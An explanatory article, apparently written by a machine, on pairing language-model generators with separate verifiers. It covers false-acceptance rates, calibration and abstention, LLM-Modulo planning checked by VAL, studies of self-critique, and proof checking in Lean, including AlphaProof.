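# Separating generation from verification in AI systems, and whether AI can reliably know what it does not know

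## What it means to separate producing an answer from checking it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in response to requests. They can write a faulty proof as fluently as a correct one, so the style of an answer is weak evidence of whether it is right. One remedy is to divide the work between a *generator*, which proposes an answer, and a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects it. When a model writes software and a set of tests then runs on it, the model is the generator and the tests are the verifier. Computer scientists have studied the difference between finding a solution and checking one since the early 1970s.

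A related question is how well a model can identify its own mistakes without outside help. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a *hallucination*. A model that could spot all of its own hallucinations would need a separate verifier much less.

### How a language model produces text

Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is". A good model gives "Berlin" by far the highest probability, "Bonn" the second highest, and "Paris" a much lower one than either. A separate rule then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation.

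*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from the text drawn from them in a single run. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Germany gives "Bonn" a probability of 2%. Random sampling will then produce "Bonn" in about two of every hundred runs, and the sentence will read as smoothly as the correct one. Always choosing the most probable token prevents this error, but it doesn't help when the most probable token is wrong. The probabilities describe which words tend to follow which, and no step in generation checks the finished sentence against the facts about Germany. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes the same point with a nursery rhyme. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" by the same operation it uses to name a capital, although only the capital is a statement of fact.

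Later training shifts the probabilities without adding a check. Developers tune a model on sample answers and on human ratings, which favours answers that the raters judged honest and helpful. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer and go back over their steps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those of DeepSeek models. Going back over the steps can catch errors, but the model generates this text by the same process as the rest of its output.

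A finished product is still more than "just autocomplete", a slogan that Lin counts among the misconceptions. A language model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The databases changed the system around the model without changing how it predicted tokens. A developer can also add a verifier to that system.

### The two errors a verifier can make

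A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an answer that is wrong under the rules it applies, and *complete* if it never rejects a right one. A program that checks every row, column and box of a finished sudoku is both. A program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but both are useless.

Most verifiers in practice are neither sound nor complete, so it matters how often they fail. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. For example, a test suite that passes 3 of 20 faulty programs has a rate of 15%. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) argues that false acceptance usually does more harm than false rejection, because the system can ask the generator to try again after a false rejection but builds on the error after a false acceptance. But a verifier that must never accept an error has to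 reject every step it has any doubt about, and the paper proves that in some settings allowing one extra false acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

*VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 current models write programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones, so they erred mostly by rejecting valid work.

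### What one check is worth

For example, a generator might be right 60% of the time, and a verifier might accept 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier would accept 57 of the 60 right ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 65 accepted answers, 57 would be right, or about 88%.

Now give the same verifier a harder set of questions, on which the generator is right only 10% of the time. It accepts 9.5 of the 10 right answers and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 35% of the time. The verifier is as good as before. There are simply many more wrong answers for it to let through. In general, if the generator is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

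share of accepted answers that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A check that accepts an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *a*/*f*, here 4.75. Odds of 3 to 2 become about 7 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 2. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's own accuracy. The gain is about 28 points in the first case and 25 in the second, but most of the answers accepted from the weaker generator are still wrong.

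Verifiers' measured error rates vary widely. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such measurements, includes a much stricter verifier, AceMath-7B-RM. This model, trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. The last two columns below apply the formula to these rates.

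| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision, generator right 60% of the time | Precision, generator right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 20% | 88% | 35% |
| Model judges in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* | 93% | 51% | 73% | 17% |
| AceMath-7B-RM in *Checking the Checkers* | 61% | 2% | 98% | 77% |
| A sound verifier | 95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

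The strict model performs much better than the lenient judges, even though it rejects more than a third of the correct answers. Its 2% figure may make it look better than it is, because researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting correct ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a verifier's rejections when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested programs that look for made-up references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are false, which the paper treats as realistic for a publication venue, only about 16% of the references flagged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent verifier, are false.

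After a rejection, the system can try again, though checking many attempts in turn creates its own problems. It can also stop and say that it has no answer, which is called *abstention*. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. With one attempt per question, coverage in the worked example is 65% on the easier questions and 27.5% on the harder ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a more selective system answers fewer questions but makes fewer errors among those it answers. An error rate therefore means little without the coverage, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods only at equal coverage.

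### Why checking can be easier than producing

How many wrong answers get past the check depends first on the task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a system checks answers and how well it produces them.

For factual questions, the gap between producing an answer and checking it is the difference between recalling and recognising. "What is the capital of France?" requires a model to produce a name from its whole vocabulary, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" requires only a yes or a no. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it confirmed 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it is asked to check both a correct and a false score for the same game, it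 will confirm only the correct one in about 70% of cases, only the false one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

This gap does not always exist. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped less on knowledge questions, because checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Experiments on fact learning by Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap opens when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it, and closes again with more exposure, which may explain why results differ.

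The computational gap between solving and checking comes from the structure of the problem. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, but filling one in may mean trying many combinations. As such puzzles get larger, the time needed to solve them grows exponentially with every known general method, while the time needed to check them grows modestly. Whether a fast general method exists is an open question, known as P versus NP. Lu and colleagues measured larger gains from verification on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual recall.

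The aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and being able to produce it, as when a reader admires Shakespeare but cannot write like him. Models show something similar when they prefer a stronger model's text to their own but cannot match it. No agreed standard separates right from wrong in these cases, so a false acceptance rate cannot be calculated.

Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing it, or harder. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, though proposing one takes a sentence. An answer key or a good set of test cases can make a slow check quick, but somebody has to prepare it first.

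### How far the verifier stands from the generator

How much the verifier resembles the generator also matters, and asking the same model again gives the least separation. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge those answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other five, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the question again did not help much either, because this repeated the original task, and in 79.0% of cases the new attempt gave the same error or a compatible one.

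Changing the task did help. Jin and colleagues had the model identify the visual detail that would decide between its answer and a rival one, then look for only that detail with both answers hidden. This cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that had the model judge without seeing its first answer. Larger models may do better than these six, but size alone does not seem to be enough. Lu and colleagues found that more accurate models gained no more from checking themselves than less accurate ones did.

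Having a different model check the answer separates the two steps further. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when a model checked itself, somewhat more when it checked another model from the same family, and most when the two came from different families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. But even unrelated models miss some of the same errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, and *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models voting together carry about as much information as two independent votes.

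Separation is greatest when the checker is a different kind of program, such as a compiler, test suite or proof checker. *FormaFin* (2026) uses a small language model to turn the clauses of financial agreements into formulas, then uses the formulas to check other models' answers about those clauses. One of the checked models answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, but 99.0% of its accepted answers were correct. By the formula above, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 0.3% of wrong ones would produce that result. A language model still writes the formulas, so a mistranslated clause can make a check wrong. Where two translators provably agreed on a clause, the share of right answers wrongly flagged fell from about 5% to at most 0.8%.

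A false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the generator and the verifier. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that one must measure it on the generator's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random mistakes and poor at catching the ones that generator tends to make. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger generators make fewer careless slips and more internally consistent errors, which verifiers accept more often. Part of this effect may come from the verifier's acceptance threshold. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared a large and a small Llama model using 19 scoring models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. The difference disappeared when the researchers reset the thresholds so that each generator's right answers passed equally often.

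### Three meanings of "knowing what it does not know"

When no outside verifier exists, checking an answer depends largely on how well the system can detect its own limits. The phrase "knowing what it does not know" covers at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

The most studied ability is recognizing that a particular answer is probably wrong. Researchers usually test it by extracting a confidence score for each answer. The scores have good *calibration* if they match how often the answers are right, so about 70% of answers scored 0.7 are right. They have good *discrimination* if right answers score higher than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that a model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination if it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.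 The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold many right answers to reduce its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

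A system may also need to recognise when no check is available. Whether one is available depends more on the question and the tools at hand than on the answer. A model may be unsure of a sudoku solution that a checker can verify immediately, or confident in a correct answer about diet that it has no way to confirm. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the success of AI in programming to the availability of checks, because the model can search for a program and a compiler or test suite can confirm it. Fields without an independent verifier cannot divide the work this way.

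The third ability is recognising that a question lies outside what the model learned. *HALLMARK* found that most of the models it tested did much worse on references dated after their training data ended, and flagged far more genuine papers as false. The models treated having no record of a paper as evidence that it did not exist. Yona and colleagues argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy have come from teaching models more facts, and few from making them better at telling where their knowledge ends.

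A single confidence score cannot distinguish these conditions. It may be low because the question is ambiguous, in which case the model should ask what the user meant, or because the model never learned the fact, in which case it should look the fact up or decline to answer. A model that declines one form of a task may also still attempt another. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, refused most requests to supply facts from thinly documented areas, but gave a judgment when asked whether a proposed answer to the same kind of question was correct.

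## Planning with a language model and an outside checker

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Planning suits a separate verifier because a program can follow the actions one by one and check whether they work. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design in which a language model suggests plans and outside programs test them. The paper also argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own. Much of that claim no longer holds for newer models, though they still make mistakes that an outside verifier would catch.

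### How the loop works

In *classical planning*, a state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which change the list. A standard test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Researchers write the rules in a formal language called PDDL, and a program called VAL checks a plan by applying its actions in order. VAL rejects the plan if any precondition is not met or if the final state does not meet the goal.

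In each round of LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and, if necessary, converts it into a format that the verifiers can read. The verifiers, which Kambhampati and colleagues call critics, then test the plan. "Hard" critics such as VAL check correctness, including timing and the use of resources. "Soft" critics assess qualities such as style, and may be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until a plan passes or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

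For example, suppose blocks A and B are on the table, block C is on top of A, and the goal is to have A on B. The model first proposes picking up A and stacking it on B. VAL rejects this plan at the first action because the hand can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Given this error, the model proposes lifting C off A, picking up A and stacking it on B. This fails at the second action because the hand is still holding C. In the third round, the model proposes lifting C off A, putting C on the table, picking up A and stacking it on B. Every precondition now holds and A ends up on B, so VAL accepts the plan.

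The hard critics guarantee that any plan they pass is correct under the rules, however poor the model is. The loop still succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a correct plan. If the rounds run out first, abstaining is justified, but whether a plan exists remains unknown.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone produced a working plan only about 12% of the time on average. With VAL checking its plans over up to 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. The rate was only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives the actions misleading names such as "succumb". VAL works just as well on these problems, but GPT-4 rarely produced a valid plan.

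### When the model criticises itself

If a model could act as its own critic, people would not have to write a separate one. Several papers from 2023, including *Reflexion* and *Self-Refine*, reported that models improve when they criticise and revise their own answers. Kambhampati and colleagues objected that some of these gains came from simulators or other outside signals, and that others were on tasks such as essay writing, which have no formal standard of correctness. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 became less accurate on school mathematics and common-sense questions after reviewing their answers.

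*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) compared self-criticism with a sound verifier on problems whose answers a program can check for correctness. The study tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring means colouring a set of points so that no two linked points share a colour.

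GPT-4 proposed an answer and either GPT-4 itself or a sound verifier judged it, for up to 15 rounds. The verifier's feedback ranged from "wrong" to a list of every error. In a further test, the researchers removed the feedback and repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer.

| Share of problems solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
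| One answer, no checking | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Same question again, up to 15 answers | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Same question again, up to 25 answers | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
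| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse on three of the four kinds of problem. In graph colouring, this was mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers, produced worse ones, and ran out of rounds. When Stechly and colleagues tested its judgement on 500 proposed colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Only 5 of the 30 it accepted were correct, a lower share than in the full set.

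GPT-4's written criticisms were also unreliable. In graph colouring it cited links that did not exist, and in the planning problems it often misjudged whether an action's preconditions held. Self-criticism generally lowered scores, but it raised GPT-4's score by 15 points in Blocksworld, where the model recognised about 85% of the correct plans.

### Why simply asking again worked

If each attempt is right with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a sound verifier will pick out a correct one. GPT-4 solved 5% of Game of 24 puzzles with a single answer, so 15 attempts with a verifier should succeed 54% of the time. GPT-4 solved only 28% this way, probably because it could solve some of the puzzles fairly often and others almost never. That was still more than five times its single-answer score. Taking the most common of 15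 answers, without a verifier, gave almost no improvement.

The same formula applies to a verifier's mistakes. GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong answers in the Game of 24. If those errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 15 wrong answers about 81% of the time. More attempts therefore help when the verifier is sound, but they give an unsound verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer.

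Asking again also used fewer tokens than giving feedback, because the prompt didn't grow with each failure. With 25 attempts, it beat every kind of feedback on three of the four kinds of problem, though with only 100 problems of each kind, differences of a few points mean little. The exception was Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 72% from asking up to 25 times. Detailed feedback can therefore help when the model can act on it.

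### Trips and schedules

Blocksworld is a toy problem, and the same research group then tested the loop on more practical ones. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a set of problems that ask for complete itineraries with flights, meals and rooms. GPT-4 Turbo delivered an itinerary every time, but only 4.4% met all the requirements. Adding critics and allowing up to ten rounds raised this to 20.6%. A system that returned only accepted itineraries would answer about a fifth of the requests and decline the rest.

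*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4o mini, a small model, handled a request for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, for $1,400. Its first itinerary was in the required format and included a morning flight, two attractions and a rented room. The critics found that the room required a longer minimum stay and that the breakfast on the third day was not in the data supplied. The controller then sent the model the original request, the failed itinerary and both objections, and asked it to fix the itinerary.

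The same study added three kinds of scheduling problem and tested three models. In trip planning, the model must order visits to several European cities using only direct flights. In meeting planning, it must schedule meetings with as many friends as possible around a city. In calendar scheduling, it must find a time that suits everyone. Each cell in the table below gives the score without the loop, then the score after up to ten rounds.

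| Task | Problems | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 180 | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The loop helped every model on every task, but it could not make up for a generator whose answers were seldom close to correct. On ten-city trips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 correct answers out of 200 to 15, and GPT-4o mini stayed at zero. Widening the search helped more than further criticism. When GPT-4o mini proposed several calendar slots in each round instead of one, its score after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. In travel planning, removing options that the critics had already ruled out raised GPT-4o's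 score from 21.1% to 36.1%.

*VerAct*, a paper by Nguyen listed at the ICLR 2026 conference, applies the same separation to agents that must respect safety limits, such as a maximum dose of medicine or a spending cap. A language model proposes each action, and a program checks it against explicit safety rules. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the agents completed 80.1% of their tasks and never broke a limit. When a language model did the checking, performance fell by 41%, mostly because the model confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. A correct rule-based check blocks every action that would break a written limit, so the absence of violations is less surprising than the completion rate.

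### Newer models plan much better

These experiments mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. Its score fell to 24% on problems that needed at least 20 steps, but adding a sound verifier raised this to 98.2% within seven rounds.

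| Task | o1-preview alone | With a sound verifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 steps or more | 24% | 98.2% | 7 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 |

On its own, o1-preview was only slightly better than GPT-4o at travel planning, but with a verifier it was far better. A stronger generator may make an outside checker more useful because more of the generator's later attempts succeed. But the process was expensive, and Valmeekam and colleagues stopped the ten-city test after four rounds, when the bill reached $535.

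Later results have weakened the claim that language models cannot plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Three conventional planning programs had half an hour per problem, and the best of them, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

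Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models mostly retrieve plans similar to ones in their training data. They cited the collapse in performance when researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But it lost only seven problems in total in the other four, which it never recognised, and retrieval alone explains that result poorly.

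The outside check is still needed. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and counted only those that passed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a third of the problems. Conventional planners also need much less computation, often taking seconds on a single processor core, and they did better in several domains. In Rovers, for example, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

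### What remains of the claim about self-checking

The most direct evidence that a model can judge its own plans, and not only write good ones, comes from Google DeepMind's *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own plans, with no outside verifier, and revised them up to ten times. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model checked each plan five times and took the majority verdict. A perfect verifier in the same loop reached 91.5%, so self-checking achieved almost all the gain that a perfect verifier did.

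Self-checking improved accuracy much more when the instructions were detailed. The full prompt contained the rules of the domain and instructions to look up each action's preconditions, test them, and write out the resulting state, which is essentially what VAL does. On problems with three to seven blocks, self-checking with this prompt raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4% without the domain rules, and 64.0% without both the rules and the three-step procedure. With only a request for general step-by-step reasoning about the plan, it was 57.5%, almost no improvement. Vague requests for criticism may therefore explain part of the earlier failures, though the models also differed.

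Even with good instructions, the model mostly erred by accepting faulty plans, and these errors built up over the rounds. On the larger Blocksworld problems in the final test, the model reached 79.5% with self-checking and 92.7% with a perfect verifier. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

Language models can therefore check their own plans fairly well when the rules are explicit and the model works through every step, so the broad claim that they cannot is false. But they still make errors, at a rate researchers must measure, whereas VAL gives a guarantee. *VerAct*'s results suggest that the error rate can still be high enough to cause problems when the checks involve dates and sums.

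Recognising that no plan exists seems harder. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, and it identified only 27 as unsolvable. In 54 cases it produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. When the researchers disguised the names, it declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. A verifier like VAL does not solve this problem, because rejecting individual plans does not show that every plan would fail.

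*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about plans. A statistical analysis suggested that the questions drew on two separate abilities, and that strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. The ability to follow individual steps and check finished plans improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but the ability to work out which states are reachable at all barely improved with either. Much larger models may behave differently.

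Theory also gives some reason for caution about long plans. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) examines whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. Its positive results cover domains with helpful structure, such as those where no action undoes a fact, but not classical planning in general. In practice, the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) found that even advanced reasoning models often misjudge their own work when they have no correct answer to compare it with. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that special training makes even small models much better at checking their own work.

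### Who writes the verifiers

VAL is a general program, but someone must still describe the actions, preconditions and effects of each new domain. In the design of Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model drafts this description and a human expert corrects it, once per domain. The user then helps fill in missing details once per problem, and nobody has to supervise the individual rounds.

The travel and scheduling experiments avoided most of this work because the researchers built their critics from the code that the benchmarks use to mark answers. The system could therefore test its answers against the marking scheme before submitting them. A real travel agency has no such code. Gundawar and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to write several of the travel critics, and the results matched the originals after small corrections to syntax and function calls. But those were simple checks,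 such as adding up costs, and the researchers had the original code to compare them with. In *VerifierBench*, model-written checkers rejected a large share of valid work, which suggests that models will not always write critics this accurately.

Human-written checks and the data behind them can also contain mistakes. The original marking code for calendar scheduling assumed that each problem had one right answer, and Gundawar and colleagues had to change it when they found problems with several. The critic for meeting planning tests whether each meeting is possible, but not whether the plan includes as many friends as possible. In the Myrtle Beach example, the room that failed the minimum-stay rule was called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". Pratt Institute is in New York, hundreds of miles from Myrtle Beach. The critics did not flag the location, presumably because the benchmark's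 data placed the room in Myrtle Beach.

Checks also miss requirements that nobody wrote down. *TREK* (2026) tested 15 agents on complex trips and scored them partly on needs that the traveller had implied but not stated. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable itinerary for 46.2% of the tasks. It met the unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed every other type of check at least 86.7% of the time. The weakest agents failed on everything, so unstated needs became the main obstacle only as planning improved.

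A travel-planning agent should sometimes ask the traveller what they want, or say that the trip is impossible, instead of producing a plan. *Trip+* (2026) found that current agents still make mistakes in choosing among these three responses, and that they often lose track of earlier requests as a conversation continues. A verifier that checks only the finished itinerary cannot catch a missed request if that request is also missing from the verifier's list of requirements.

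## Mathematics with a proof checker

VAL can check a plan only after someone has described the actions of the domain. Mathematics needs less of this preparation, because every problem uses the same rules of logic and the same short list of axioms. A *proof checker* is a program that applies those rules to every step of a proof written in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed such a check down to the foundations. Mathematicians had formal proofs of some famous results before AI systems began to write formal proofs, including the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres.

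Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to use Lean is its library, Mathlib. Mathlib contains about 2.5 million lines of definitions and proved theorems, and a new proof can use any of them.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement and its proof are separate pieces of text. The following line contains both, for the simple theorem that if *p* and *q* are true, then *q* and *p* are true:

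```
theorem swap_example (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The brackets introduce two arbitrary statements, *p* and *q*, and a proof `h` that both hold. Next comes the claim, `q ∧ p`. Everything after `:=` is the proof. It takes the second half of `h`, which proves *q*, and the first half, which proves *p*, and pairs them in that order. Lean works out what each piece proves, compares the result with the claim and accepts the theorem. Now suppose the author forgets to swap the halves:

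```
theorem swap_example (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.1, h.2⟩
```

Lean stops with an error because `h.1` proves *p* where the claim needs a proof of *q*. Lean has rejected only this proof, and the claim is still true.

Lean rejects subtler mistakes in the same way. A well-known trick "proves" that 2 = 1. It starts with *a* = *b* and multiplies both sides by *a* to get *a*² = *ab*. Subtracting *b*² from both sides and factoring gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling *a* − *b* leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, which becomes 2 = 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1. A hurried reader may not notice that the cancellation divides by zero. In Lean, the theorem that allows cancelling requires a proof that the cancelled factor is not zero. No such proof is possible here because *a* − *b* is zero, so the argument fails at that step. Lean checks only the formal steps, so it makes no difference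 how persuasive the wording is or whether a professor, a language model or a random text generator wrote them.

Most Lean users write *tactics*, short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", rather than every step of a proof. A large part of Lean's software then searches for the detailed proof. Polu, Han and Sutskever, who built an early theorem-proving model at OpenAI, compare this detailed form to assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor runs. Mistakes in the search software do not make a false theorem pass, because a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the detailed proof from the beginning.

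The idea of a protected core is about half a century old. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) traces it to Robin Milner, who designed a programming language in which only the code holding the rules of inference could create theorems. The kernel must reject bad proofs itself, because an attacker can bypass the rest of the system and send it a proof directly (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026).

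A proof can also pass Lean's check while assuming too much. An author can add the desired theorem as an axiom, or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning. Lean can therefore list every axiom a theorem depends on. A normal proof uses at most three: one treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and one governs the merging of equivalent objects. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a judging program for Lean proofs, tests whether a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement someone else wrote, using only permitted axioms.

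The kernel is software, so it can have bugs too. In 2026 it accepted a false proof that exploited a bug, which Lean's developers fixed soon after it was reported. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean, so that users can check a proof with several different programs. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against errors in the software that turns con-leche into a running program.

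Con-leche is about as close to a sound verifier as software gets, but its guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### AlphaProof: learning from what the checker accepts

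A sound verifier is useful for training as well as for checking finished work. Polu and colleagues had a model search for proofs, trained it on the ones that Lean accepted, and repeated the process on statements of graded difficulty, so that proving easier statements prepared it for harder ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), used the same idea on a much larger scale.

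The first obstacle was a shortage of formal problems. Mathematicians have written millions of exercises in ordinary language but few in Lean. The researchers trained a language model to translate the exercises into Lean, and it turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is still a well-defined problem, and Lean can check any proof of it.

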